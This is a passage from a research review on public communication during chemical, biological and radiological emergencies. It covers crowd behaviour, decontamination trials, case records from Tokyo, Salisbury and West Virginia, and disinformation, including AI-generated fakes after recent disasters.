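Carter and colleagues based the full style partly on the social identity approach, a theory of how people behave as members of groups. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) reports that decades of research have found that panic is rare and that survivors often help one another, including strangers. Emergency planners, however, have often assumed that crowds panic.

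The theory attributes this to a sense of common fate. Passengers on a train usually think of themselves as individuals. If something threatens all of them, they may begin to think of themselves as one group, care more about each other's safety and expect help in return. Drury and colleagues cite a survey of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile. People who were more exposed to the disaster had a stronger sense of common fate. Those with a stronger sense of common fate identified more with other survivors, and those who identified more gave more emotional support.

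Emergency responders are not automatically part of this group. They wear masks and give orders, and they may tell people to undress in public. If they explain why this is necessary and respect people's privacy, the crowd is more likely to see their authority as fair and justified. People can then identify with the responders and adopt their goal of getting everyone clean. Responders need this cooperation because there are too few of them to force a large crowd through the showers.

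People who think the responders are treating them unfairly may still help each other, but Carter and colleagues suggest that they might do so to leave the scene or to challenge the responders' authority. Leaving could spread the chemical to other people and to hospitals.

The Sussex experiment supports the early steps of this account better than the last one. On a seven-point scale, volunteers rated the firefighters' legitimacy at 6.41 in the full session, 5.01 in the standard session and 4.85 in the brief session. Those who saw the firefighters as more legitimate also identified with them more. But the link between these feelings and willingness to comply in a real incident was weak and could have been due to chance. The statistical model explained only 3% of the variation in willingness. This may be because most volunteers said they would comply, which left little variation to explain.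 The researchers revised the model after the original version fitted the data poorly.

If the theory is right, a false claim that responders are lying could do more harm than a false claim about the chemical itself, because it would weaken people's reason to follow any of the responders' instructions. The Sussex experiment did not include a false claim, so it could not test this. *Mass Casualty Decontamination Guidance and Psychosocial Aspects of CBRN Incident Management* examined 19 official guidance documents for responders and found that only three recognised that responders' own behaviour affects the crowd.

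### Explaining the danger and the remedy

A good explanation can cover how dangerous the chemical is and why the recommended action works. Symons tested these two elements separately in a randomised trial, reported in *Development of a communication intervention to facilitate adherence to initial decontamination procedures*. The 132 participants wore virtual reality headsets and experienced a six-minute chemical incident from a casualty's point of view. A police officer with a loudhailer told them to undress to their underwear, wipe their skin with tissue paper and wait for a shower.

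The message had six versions, and 22 people heard each one. The officer stressed the danger, played it down or simply said there had been a suspected release. In half of the versions, he also explained how the actions would protect people.

Participants who heard why the actions worked were more likely to expect to wipe their skin, an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Those who heard a strong warning about the danger were more likely to expect to undress than those who heard only of a suspected release, an effect of roughly 0.5 standard deviations. Neither the explanation nor the warning changed whether people expected to leave or go straight to hospital. The researchers had predicted that the explanation would reduce both, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effect of communication on willingness to adhere to initial decontamination protocols* (2018).

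One reason may be that few participants expected to go to hospital in any case. On a seven-point scale, the median answer was 1 for whether they would go straight there and 3 for whether they would want to. In the Israeli trial, by contrast, 45% thought they would probably go. The Israeli participants were reading about an attack, while those in the virtual reality trial had an officer in front of them who promised that a shower was coming. Casualties may be more willing to stay where they are when they can see help arriving.

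The answers also show that undressing in public is hard. The median answer was 6 for whether people would undress, but only 4 for whether they would want to. People were less likely to expect to undress if they were more concerned about embarrassment or other downsides, and more likely if they trusted the officer more.

Playing down the danger may make people distrust responders. In a pilot study of 56 people, some who read the reassuring message suspected that the officer was hiding the truth to prevent panic. One wrote, "I would think he was lying". This evidence is weak, because the main trial found no significant difference in trust between the versions, but it fits the CDC's advice to be honest from the start. Symons concludes that responders should not avoid telling people they are in danger, because people need to know this to understand why they should act.

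### True advice that sounds wrong

In the London focus groups described in *Public perceptions of emergency decontamination*, 62 people discussed what they would do after a chemical release. Many thought that wiping the chemical off with "blue roll", the absorbent paper that ambulances carry, would be pointless, and some feared that it would spread the chemical over their skin. They had more confidence in a shower.

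Experiments on skin show that absorbent paper can work well for liquid chemicals, according to *Mass Casualty Decontamination for Chemical Incidents* (Collins, James and colleagues, 2021). In one study with a harmless test substance, volunteers who used at least ten sheets had about a third as much left on their skin as those who used fewer. For many liquids, starting quickly matters more than the choice of absorbent material. Corrosive chemicals and powders may need water.

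Someone could exploit this gap between what works and what people believe by posting that paper is useless and that everyone should go straight to hospital. Many people would find this more plausible than the official advice. Planners can predict such a claim, so it is a good candidate for fact-based prebunking.

Focus group participants who read about responders who explained what they were doing and why rated their willingness to use the paper at 6.47, compared with 5.20 among those who read about responders who gave little information. They also expected to feel less embarrassed. The explanations did much less to reduce demand for medical care. Participants' average rating for how likely they were to seek further treatment after decontamination was 6.25 with the fuller information and 6.70 without it, both near the top of the scale. They wanted a check-up, a helpline or a card with a number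 to call. Giving people one of these at the scene might keep some low-risk patients out of hospital, although the study did not test this.

### Advice before an incident

All the messages so far reached people after the imaginary incident had begun. *Recommendations for improving public engagement with pre-incident information materials*, a 2020 systematic review by Carter, Drury and Amlôt, examined 41 studies and three earlier reviews of pre-incident information. According to Aoun's (2022) summary in *Public engagement with pre-incident information materials for initial response*, the materials improved people's knowledge, preparedness and intentions. There was too little evidence to tell whether these gains lasted, and the reviewers called for more intensive ways of teaching the public.

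The London focus groups provide a little evidence on how long the gains last. Participants' average rating of their knowledge and confidence rose from 2.82 before the session to 4.27 afterwards, and was 4.48 three months later. But only 24% of participants, about 15 people, answered the final questionnaire, and they may have been the most interested. Participants had also spent about two hours discussing the subject, far longer than most people will spend reading a poster.

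Britain's "Remove, Remove, Remove" campaign requires much less of people. It condenses the immediate advice into a short message that the emergency services and crowd safety staff can share. *Public Perceptions of the “Remove, Remove, Remove” Information Campaign* (2021) reports a survey of 1,000 people in which respondents called the information useful and thought the recommended actions would be effective. Carter's focus groups also liked the campaign's poster. These results are encouraging, but people had the advice in front of them when they judged it, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would remember in an emergency.

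Many people may never read the advice. Most participants in Hildebrand and Bleetman's study of emergency booklets did not remember reading them. Some may have read the booklets and forgotten them, but they may well have forgotten the advice too. Short slogans, repeated where people already wait, such as stations and stadiums, might reach more people, but the "Remove, Remove, Remove" survey did not test this.

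Pre-incident information might also help protect people from false claims. Someone who already knows to undress and wipe their skin can compare that advice with a post telling them to do the opposite. Neither the London focus groups nor the "Remove, Remove, Remove" survey showed participants a false instruction afterwards, so they provide no direct evidence that this works.

### Whether advance advice frightens people

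*Communicating with the public about marauding terrorist firearms attacks* (Pearce, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 3,003 people in Britain and Denmark that tested whether official worries about alarming the public are justified. Britain already told people to "Run, Hide, Tell" in a gun or knife attack, while Denmark gave no such advice, largely for fear of scaring people. Participants watched a film with the British advice, read a leaflet or received no information.

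The advice did not make people in either country think that an attack was more likely or that they were in greater personal danger. In Britain, people who saw the film rated their personal risk slightly lower than people who received no information (2.38 compared with 2.56 on a five-point scale). In both countries, the film and the leaflet increased trust in police advice and confidence that the security services were prepared.

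This is good evidence against the idea that such campaigns cause alarm, but it comes from a different kind of attack, and chemicals and pathogens are less familiar than guns. The researchers also measured perceived risk, which is not quite the same as fear. The Israeli trial offers some support from a more similar scenario. After reading about a chemical, biological or radiological attack, 64% of participants wanted more information about how to prepare.

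The "Run, Hide, Tell" advice also changed what people said they would do in an imaginary attack on a shopping centre. Even without advice, 76% of those who gave a definite answer said they would find a safe route and run. But many also intended to do something dangerous, such as going into a shop to look for the person they were with. The share who intended to run without also waiting or going to look for their companion was 19% in the group with no information, 33% with the leaflet and 40% with the film. Pearce and colleagues think the film did better mainly because it explained the reasons for the advice, which the leaflet mostly didn't.

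The advice was less successful once people had found a hiding place. More than 80% of people in every group said they would immediately call the police, although an attacker might hear them. Only 22% of those who saw the film, and 11% of those who read the leaflet, said they would silence their phone and call nobody. The leaflet group did no better on this than people given no advice.

People were less likely to intend the safest actions if they thought the advice would stop them helping someone they cared about, or would put that person in danger. Trust in the police no longer predicted whether people would follow the advice once the researchers accounted for this concern and for people's confidence in the advice and in their own ability to follow it. A parent told to stay indoors during a chemical release may face the same conflict if their child is at school across town. Officials could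 tell parents in advance how schools will protect children. This would also make parents less likely to go out to collect their children because of a false message.

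## Records of real chemical and biological incidents

The experiments used imaginary attacks, so nobody in them was in danger. In several real incidents, many people who were not seriously hurt sought medical help, but there is little sign of mass panic. Some of the worst communication failures happened when officials spoke late, presented uncertain information as settled or held back a warning for fear of causing alarm. The records cannot show how many people better communication would have protected, because there is no record of the same incident with better communication.

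### What a case record can show

Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that researchers often study natural outbreaks instead. *How to reduce the impact of “low-risk patients” following a bioterrorist incident* (Rubin and Dickmann, 2010) used SARS, pneumonic plague and the 2001 US anthrax letters to judge how many unexposed people might seek treatment after an attack. *Lessons from Select Public Health Events Having Relevance to Bioterrorism Preparedness* (Chapman and Zilinskas) examined how three cities, in Oregon, India and Canada, responded to unusual outbreaks.

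The record of a real incident can show that something went wrong, when it happened and how many people came to hospital. It is poor evidence of what would have happened otherwise because, unlike a trial, it has no control group. Researchers also probably write more about failures than about incidents that passed without trouble, so the published cases may make official communication look worse than it usually is.

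### People who sought help without being badly hurt

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 12 deaths, 54 severe injuries, 980 people moderately affected and more than 5,000 others who sought help. Pearce also counts more than 5,000, and describes them as people with symptoms but no direct exposure.

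The line between victims and low-risk patients is less clear than these figures suggest. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) reports 13 dead and more than 6,000 made ill, which seems to count most of the low-risk patients as victims. A passenger who felt unwell might have breathed in a trace of the gas or might have been frightened, and going to hospital was sensible in either case.

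Bodas and colleagues quote an earlier assessment that timely and accurate communication "might have reduced" the number of people who sought care two or more days after the attack. This is plausible, because by then officials had had time to explain who was at risk. It is less clear what they could have said in the first hours. Pearce reports that survivors said the difficulty of reaching the emergency services and the wait for responders had themselves caused fear and chaos.

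The ratio of people seeking help to people harmed can be far higher. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took radioactive material from an abandoned medical machine without knowing what it was. People then rushed to get tested, which Pearce blames partly on poor communication. The table compares Tokyo and Goiânia with a 2014 chemical spill in West Virginia.

| Incident | People clearly harmed | People who sought care or a check | Approximate ratio |
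|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | 1,046 killed or at least moderately affected | More than 5,000 others | 5 to 1 |
| Goiânia, 1987 | 249 contaminated, of whom some died | More than 112,000 | 450 to 1 |
| West Virginia, 2014 | 13 admitted to hospital | Nearly 600 emergency visits | 46 to 1 |

The rows count different things, and a radiation check uses less hospital capacity than an emergency visit. Even so, the range is too wide for any single multiplier to be much use for planning. Bodas and colleagues cite one estimate that low-risk patients may outnumber real ones by as much as 20 to 1, which is far too high for Tokyo and far too low for Goiânia.

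After the anthrax letters, which killed five people, many Americans obtained antibiotics they did not need. Pearce writes that thousands bought them, while Bodas and colleagues report that 5% of Americans acquired them against official advice, which would be about 14 million people. Bodas and colleagues also say that 20% took the drugs without a proper prescription, but this cannot mean 20% of all Americans if only 5% had obtained any. It is therefore clear from the records that people ignored the advice, but the number who did so is uncertain.

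None of these surges required a false claim. A false message sending people to hospital would add to existing demand, and investigators would struggle to tell afterwards how many people had come because of it. This fits the Israeli experiment, in which a crude rumour had no detectable effect on people who were already inclined to go.

### A population with masks and instructions

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Israel prepared its public unusually thoroughly for a chemical attack. The government issued gas masks and automatic injectors of atropine, an antidote to nerve agents, and told people to shelter in sealed rooms. Iraq then fired 39 missiles at Israeli cities. None carried a chemical warhead, so any harm from the masks, injectors and sealed rooms resulted from preparing for a chemical attack that did not happen.

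*Untoward effects of gas masks during Persian Gulf war* (Klaus, Borkan and Reis, 1991) says that seven people reportedly suffocated because they left the plastic seal on their mask's filter. That is more than the one death directly caused by a missile in the final official count of 13 deaths, as reported by Human Rights Watch, though other official statements gave different figures.

The atropine injectors caused many injuries but no known deaths among children. *Atropine Poisoning in Children During the Persian Gulf Crisis* (Amitai, Almog and colleagues, 1992) surveyed 22 hospitals and found 268 children who had needed emergency care after misuse of an injector. Three-quarters of the injections were in a finger or palm, which suggests accidents. Of the 240 children whom doctors assessed, 20 had severe effects. Amitai and colleagues still supported giving injectors to children at risk of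 a nerve agent attack, because the antidote could save their lives and the accidental doses had killed nobody.

Fear may also have caused deaths. Dayan, Pauzner and colleagues, in *Effect of Iraqi missile war on incidence of acute myocardial infarction*, found a sharp rise in heart attacks and sudden deaths in their area during the first days of the war, compared with five other periods, and attributed it to fright. Barach, Rivkind and colleagues (1998), in *Emergency preparedness and response in Israel during the Gulf War*, also found an abrupt rise in deaths on the first day, but linked some of the sudden deaths to wearing tight masks in sealed rooms. The first alert lasted 140 minutes, which may have made breathing problems worse. People were frightened and wearing masks at the same time, so researchers cannot separate the two causes using these records.

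Barach and colleagues also describe falls, hip fractures, irritation from bleach, and carbon monoxide poisoning from kerosene heaters in sealed rooms. They conclude that planners failed to foresee the need for better-fitting masks, hands-on training and special guidance for older people.

Israelis had received pre-incident instructions, but these were not enough for equipment that many people had never practised using under stress. Britain's advice to undress and wipe the skin should be safer in this respect because it involves no equipment. The injuries also show how a false chemical warning could harm people with no chemical present, if they sealed their rooms and lit a heater.

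### Calm after the London polonium poisoning

In November 2006, the former Russian intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko died in London of poisoning with polonium, a radioactive substance. The authorities had to trace people who might have been exposed, including hotel guests who had since returned to other countries. Bodas and colleagues report that only 11% of Londoners saw a threat to their own health and that few people needed support from the health authorities. They credit official communication, which explained that the situation was under control and the risk to the public was limited.

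Pearce offers another explanation. People who are not directly affected by a targeted poisoning may see it as a one-off that does not concern them, whereas the anthrax letters turned up in several places and seemed able to reach anybody. Officials in London therefore had an easier message to deliver, and their reassurance may have worked partly because it matched what people already thought.

Both explanations could be true, but which one mattered more affects planning. The same approach might work after an attack on a crowd if communication kept London calm, but it might not if the target mattered more. One incident is not enough to tell, and a survey taken after the announcements cannot show what Londoners would have thought without them.

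### Ten hours to the first public warning

The West Virginia spill is a much clearer case of failure. On the morning of 9 January 2014, a chemical used to clean coal leaked from a storage tank into the Elk River, which supplied drinking water to about 300,000 people. Manuel (2014), in *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, judged the response against the six principles in the CDC's manual. The timing alone shows how far it fell short of the first principle, to speak early:

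| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 8:15 am | Residents begin to report a strong smell of liquorice |
| Just before noon | The company, Freedom Industries, reports the leak after inspectors order it to |
| Shortly after 4 pm | The water company detects the chemical in treated water |
| 5:50 pm | The water company tells customers not to use the water |
| 6 pm | Officials hold their first news conference |

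People had been drinking and bathing in the water all day. The company then damaged its credibility further by changing its account of the leak. It first estimated the leak at 1,000 to 2,500 gallons, then raised the figure to 7,500 and later 10,000. It also took almost two weeks to disclose that the tank had contained a second chemical mixture. Every member of the public Manuel interviewed cited the rising estimates as a reason for mistrust.

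Officials did better on accuracy, but they did not clearly explain to the public the limits of the level they set for safe drinking water, including the lack of data on long-term effects. CDC had almost no data on the main chemical, so staff took a single toxicity figure from the manufacturer's safety sheet, made standard allowances for uncertainty, and arrived at one part per million. An expert group later reviewed unpublished studies by the manufacturer and agreed that this level was suitable for short-term screening.

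The water company began lifting its order on 13 January. Two days later, the state advised pregnant women to keep drinking bottled water until tests could no longer detect the chemical. Officials meant this as an extra precaution, but it left residents wondering whether the water was safe for anyone. Pearce describes a similar reaction in Norway after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when parents learned that children could play outside while cattle had to stay indoors. Keeping cattle away from contaminated grass was meant to protect the milk that children drank, but the authorities had not explained this. Someone spreading disinformation could easily present either pair of instructions as proof of a cover-up without inventing any facts.

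Many residents trusted Rahul Gupta, head of the local health department, more than any other official. When people came to hospital with symptoms they blamed on the water, the state health officer suggested that flu or anxiety might be the cause. Gupta told a public meeting that nobody could yet dismiss the symptoms as flu or anxiety. He attended angry meetings, gave residents daily updates and told them what his department did not know.

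Gupta's experience supports the CDC's advice to be honest about uncertainty, but it is weak evidence that honesty was the reason people trusted him. He also agreed with residents who were angry at the state, which may have made him popular regardless of what else he said. A later survey of 171 households found that 8% considered no source of information reliable. Nobody had asked the same question before the spill, so the survey cannot show how much the response had reduced trust.

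### The warning that officials did not give in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England, after exposure to the nerve agent Novichok. Nearly four months later, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, a bottle he had found that looked like perfume. It contained Novichok, and she died on 8 July. The public inquiry into her death examined whether officials should have warned people in March not to pick up unknown objects.

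On 9 March, the health agency's response group recorded that officials were moving towards issuing such a warning. A planning document written the following week listed the accidental discovery of discarded nerve agent as one of its scenarios. But nobody issued the warning. According to notes of an interview in June, before the second poisoning, officials had decided not to "stoke panic by issuing public messages about this hypothetical scenario". Pearce also quotes these words.

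The inquiry found this decision reasonable given what officials knew. Trained attackers seemed unlikely to have left the poison where somebody might find it. If they had, it could have been anywhere they had travelled, including London, so a useful warning would have had to reach a vast number of people. The warning would also have implied that anyone might unknowingly touch the poison on an ordinary surface, which people could do little to avoid. The inquiry was also concerned that alarmed residents might overwhelm the police and medical services with well-meaning reports.

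The inquiry also could not determine whether a warning would have saved Sturgess. Rowley had probably found the bottle before any warning could have gone out, and he often picked up discarded things. He or Sturgess might or might not have remembered the advice months later. The case therefore shows that fear of panic affected what the public learned, but not that this fear caused Sturgess's death.

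The inquiry criticised parts of the public health response. Officials had failed to record their decision not to warn the public, and guidance for emergency workers did not mention that they could mistake nerve agent poisoning for an opiate overdose. But the inquiry explicitly declined to criticise the decision itself. Birnberg Peirce, the law firm that published a statement for the Sturgess family, read the findings more broadly, as showing that the public health response was deficient.

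The advice officials did give in March was also hard to get right. A week after the attack, they told people who had visited a particular pub or restaurant to wash their clothes and wipe their belongings. To reassure everyone else, they added that this applied to fewer than 500 people, but some listeners took the number to mean that hundreds were in danger. Chris Whitty, who chaired the government's scientific advisory group, later said the advice "didn't land brilliantly well". Residents also wondered why the advice had taken a week, and why they could walk freely through streets where workers wore full protective suits.

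In the second incident, officials themselves spread false information. Police initially assumed that Rowley and Sturgess had taken drugs, and on 2 July they warned local drug users. Officers also described Sturgess as a known addict, although the inquiry found no evidence that she used drugs. When the Chief Medical Officer finally told people not to pick up unknown objects, she said she was repeating her advice from March. She believed this, but it was untrue. The Home Secretary repeated the error in Parliament, and the health agency repeated it to the World Health Organization.

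Neither mistake was disinformation, because nobody meant to deceive. But someone trying to persuade the public that the authorities were lying could have used both. A written record of the March decision would probably have prevented the second mistake.

### Deliberate falsehoods

The clearest example of an invented chemical emergency is a hoax in Louisiana on 11 September 2014. Residents of St Mary Parish received text messages warning of toxic fumes, while dozens of Twitter accounts described an explosion at a local chemical plant and shared faked news reports about it. There had been no explosion. The journalist Adrian Chen, writing in The New York Times Magazine in 2015, linked the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts.

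Local officials could easily check this falsehood by calling the plant, but the plant's owner still took about two hours to deny it publicly. By then, anyone who believed the messages could already have fled or sealed their home. Nobody seems to have measured how many residents acted on the messages.

State disinformation about real attacks has more often concerned who was responsible than what people should do. After the Salisbury poisoning, researchers at King's College London counted 138 separate and often contradictory accounts of it in four weeks of coverage by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Together, these accounts could give the impression that nobody knew what had happened. It would have been difficult to prepare a fact-based prebunk against so many versions, but a technique-based one could have warned people to expect many competing explanations.

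In Syria, false accounts also targeted the rescuers. After a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018, Russian and Syrian officials said that rescue workers had staged it. Nearly five years later, in January 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force was responsible. The false account could circulate throughout that time. Residents who believe that rescuers fake attacks may be less willing to follow rescuers' instructions in the next one.

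In March 2022, Russia accused the United States of using laboratories in Ukraine to develop biological weapons. The accusation built on the fact that the United States had funded public health laboratories there. The UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme. The American government had publicly predicted false-flag claims around the invasion, but without a control group, it is not possible to tell what effect the prediction had.

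The European Union's EUvsDisinfo database collects claims like these. It can show which stories pro-Russian outlets repeat and when those stories begin, but not whether people believed them. The King's College count has the same limitation, and neither source can show whether a false account changed anyone's behaviour in an emergency.

### Whether people panicked

Officials in Salisbury worried about panic, which Pearce distinguishes from ordinary fear. Pearce counts behaviour as panic only if, besides fear, it involves a struggle for scarce or shrinking resources, people putting their own safety before helping others, irrational actions, and the spread of these reactions from person to person. Panic in this sense is very rare.

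Israel in 1991 is a useful case because the whole country feared a chemical attack for weeks. *Israeli psychological casualties of the Persian Gulf war* (1991) reports that distress was high but that people generally continued to function, even those who had been injured or had lost their homes. Granot (1994), in *Psychiatric Admissions and the Gulf War*, examined three years of psychiatric admissions and found no statistical support for a lasting effect. At one family practice, Nakar, Kahan and colleagues (1996), in *The influence of SCUD missile attacks*, found that visits fell by half compared with a year earlier, although psychological consultations rose. This drop is almost the opposite of the surge in Tokyo, and may have occurred because patients put off minor complaints.

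People also helped one another after the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, in Syria, where there was no organised emergency service. *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta* describes neighbours carrying casualties and volunteers driving them to field hospitals. All 14 survivors interviewed said they had improvised masks from household items. One had put onion peel in hers because she had "heard from others" that it might help. Fourteen survivors cannot represent a whole district, and people may be reluctant to admit that they pushed past somebody. But the interviews show how quickly people can turn to hearsay when they have no usable advice.

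Too little fear can also be a problem. In the 2020 terrorist attack in Streatham, London, the attacker had what looked like canisters strapped to his chest. Pearce reports that staff and customers in a nearby café were reluctant to leave even though a visibly agitated police officer was urging them to. Planners who expect a crowd to run may not prepare for people who stay put or go towards the danger to find a relative.

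People who bought antibiotics in 2001 came closer to panic, since they may have been competing for a limited supply. But anyone who wrongly believed the drugs would protect them was acting on a mistake that good information might have corrected. Flight is equally hard to classify. Hundreds of thousands of people left the Indian city of Surat during a plague outbreak in 1994. Leaving may have seemed the safest choice for each family, but it risked carrying the disease elsewhere. By contrast, Barach and colleagues believe that mass evacuation in Israel helped limit deaths from the missiles.

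Large numbers of frightened people can therefore overwhelm hospitals or spread a disease without panicking, so the inquiry's concern about too many well-meaning reports in Salisbury was reasonable. But withholding information to prevent this is risky, because people without official advice still have to decide what to do.

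## AI-generated falsehoods observed in recent emergencies

Between January 2025 and March 2026, people in Britain saw a group of 112 AI-made or AI-altered falsehoods tens of millions of times. In Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a 2026 report with the University of Westminster, researchers judged that 46 of them could cause or contribute to specific harm. Similar fakes now follow attacks and disasters, sometimes within a day or two, and corrections on X usually appear after most of the sharing is over. But most misleading pictures and videos on X are still genuine and falsely described. Researchers have mostly counted views, likes and shares of AI fakes rather than studying what people did after seeing them.

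### Rating harm

The 112 items included videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. The researchers call them a snapshot of some of the possible effects, not a representative sample. The 46 items are 41% of the collection, but such items probably make up a smaller share of all AI-made falsehoods, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look important.

The researchers forecast harm with a method that Peter Cunliffe-Jones developed by studying 250 false or misleading claims. Some had contributed to real harm, and others that looked similar had not. As Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, explains, the method asks three questions:

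- Would the claim, if believed, leave people with a substantially false understanding of events?
- Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
- Are those people able and motivated to act on it?

Harm here means something others can verify, such as injury, violence or damage to a business, and excludes false beliefs and momentary fright. Of the 112 items, 94 created a substantially false understanding, and the other 18 were wrong only in minor ways.

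The number of people who must believe a falsehood before it does harm depends on the kind of harm. In 2016, thousands of Americans believed a false story about child abuse at a Washington pizza restaurant, but only one of them attacked it. Changing an election result would take thousands of believers. A chemical emergency could involve both kinds of harm. A false all-clear could injure each person who believed it, while a false instruction to go to hospital would overwhelm the hospital only if many people obeyed.

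Raters therefore saw a plausible route to harm in 46 items, which does not mean that all 46 hurt somebody. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that getting different people to apply the method consistently is difficult, and wants independent researchers to compare its forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecast harms, such as changes in political attitudes, are slow and have little to do with the first days of an emergency.

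### Fakes after the Bondi Beach shooting

The false police announcement after the Bondi Beach shooting was an altered video of a real press conference. Whoever made it kept the footage of the commissioner, Krissy Barrett, but replaced her voice and altered her mouth to match. The clip carried The Guardian's watermark, and Elmas found that its head movements were almost identical to those in the newspaper's genuine video. The fake blamed the attack on four Indian nationals, and many of the accounts sharing it were based in Pakistan.

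According to Digiteye India's *Did AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett claim 4 Indians arrested*, one post of the clip gained more than 46,000 views. The Quint, an Indian news site, also checked a second altered video making the same claim. One detection tool gave that video's audio an authenticity score of 4 out of 100, but another failed to identify the video as AI-generated. Someone who used only the second tool might have become more confident that the video was real.

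| Date in December 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | Two gunmen attack a Hanukkah celebration |
| 18 | The commissioner speaks at a real press conference |
| 20 | An X user posts the altered version |
| 21 | The Quint publishes its fact check |
| 23 | Elmas publishes a fact check for the news agency AAP |

Other fakes also relied on the authority of officials. AAP's *Manipulated video spreads confusion about Bondi Beach gunmen* describes false audio added to video of the state premier's press conference, making him appear to reveal the gunmen's nationality before anyone had confirmed it. AAP's *AI video falsely links Bondi Beach gunmen to Pakistan* reports that an AI-generated video led people to claim that the prime minister had cancelled all Pakistani citizens' visas.

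These three fakes were about blame and punishment, much like the Russian accounts of the Salisbury poisoning. They could have stirred up hostility towards Indians or Pakistanis, but they did not tell anyone to leave home or refuse treatment. They are good evidence that people will fake an official's voice after an attack, but weak evidence of how the public would respond to a fake safety instruction.

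AAP found at least a dozen falsehoods and conspiracy theories about the attack, according to 1News' *Fake hero, AI lies* (2025). One was a website story that credited an invented man, Edward Crabtree, with disarming a gunman, when the real rescuer was Ahmed Al Ahmed. The reporter named on the story was also invented, and the website was registered on the day of the attack, according to J-Wire's *Fake hero and AI lies*.

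### Disaster footage and invented storms

Many fakes seem to be made for attention, or the advertising money it can bring, rather than for a political aim. In July 2026, *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas) described AI-generated and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China. In October, *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* (Summers) reported on a Facebook page run from Sri Lanka that posed as an Australian news site and presented AI images as photographs of breaking news.

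Fake storm warnings in the United States more closely resembled official emergency messages. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact check from 18 September, describes posts that each had a colourful radar map of one state, a list of its main cities, and warnings of floods and power cuts. The makers changed the place names and left the rest much the same. One map showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana, hundreds of miles from the sea.

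The posts did not include a date for the storm's arrival, so they looked urgent whenever somebody saw them. The Lead Stories article taught readers to notice the missing date, which makes it a small technique-based prebunk. That lesson suits this template but would not help against a fake that included a date. Checking with the weather service would work against both.

Much of the advice in the posts was sound, such as never driving through standing water. The greater danger may be that people who see many false warnings start to ignore real ones, but Lead Stories documented only the posts, not their effect on readers.

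Two other cases are closer to CBRN emergencies. In October 2026, social media users shared a video of a mushroom cloud with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) found that the clip was AI-made and had been circulating since 2025. People can therefore reuse AI fakes in later crises, as they do real footage, though fact-checkers may recognise an old fake faster than a new one.

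The second case was an AI-generated news report about health that spread on Facebook and featured a prominent Czech cardiologist. In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková uses it to argue that Meta, which owns Facebook, has moved from removing such material towards labelling it and leaving users to judge. In an outbreak, a fake doctor could be especially persuasive by exploiting the trust people place in real ones. Videos of real doctors and nurses reduced holiday travel in the American trial by Breza and colleagues.

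### Rumours that needed no AI

People spread equally damaging rumours before these tools were widely available. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, thousands of people claimed the government had started them with an energy weapon, according to Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). FEMA also saw accounts linked to China blaming a "weather weapon". Other accounts said FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for emergency aid.

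The rumour about aid could have done the most direct harm, by discouraging survivors from seeking help. It was frightening even without a realistic picture because it recalled the seizure of land from native Hawaiians, and anyone could have typed it in a sentence.

The 2018 floods in the Indian state of Kerala are a clearer example of falsehoods changing what people did. Messages on WhatsApp falsely claimed that a dam was about to burst. According to an article for emergency communicators from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience (AIDR), worried residents blocked roads as they tried to escape, and emergency operations came to a halt. False reports of road closures also delayed rescuers. The article links some of the nearly 500 deaths to the way people and agencies responded to disinformation, but does not estimate how many.

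The Kerala rumours warned people of an immediate danger and implied what to do, as a false evacuation order would after a chemical release. AI makes it easier to add a convincing official, a local map or a video, but the record from Kerala suggests that frightened people may act on a simple message without them.

### How common AI fakes are on X

The largest counts come from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users add notes to misleading posts. A note appears under a post only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

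Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 91,452 posts with such notes from January 2023 to January 2025. A language model classed 5% of them as AI-generated. This figure is rough, because three research assistants who checked 400 posts thought that 22% of those the model had classed as not AI-generated did contain AI material, and the assistants often disagreed with one another.

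*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers only posts with pictures or videos, and includes notes that were never displayed. Its data run to January 2026.

| Type of misleading material | Share of images | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, but with a false description | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

The two studies counted different things, so the share of AI-generated posts may not have tripled between them. But Chrysidis and colleagues found a steady rise within their own data, often with a jump after a company released a new image or video generator.

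AI fakes also attracted a disproportionate share of attention. Chrysidis and colleagues defined a viral post as one in the top 1% each month for likes, reposts and replies. On average, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all misleading images in the data. If AI accounts for 16% of misleading images, it would account for about 25% of the viral ones. The ratio for videos was 1.25. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-generated posts received about 11% more reposts and 34% more likes than other misleading posts, after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count.

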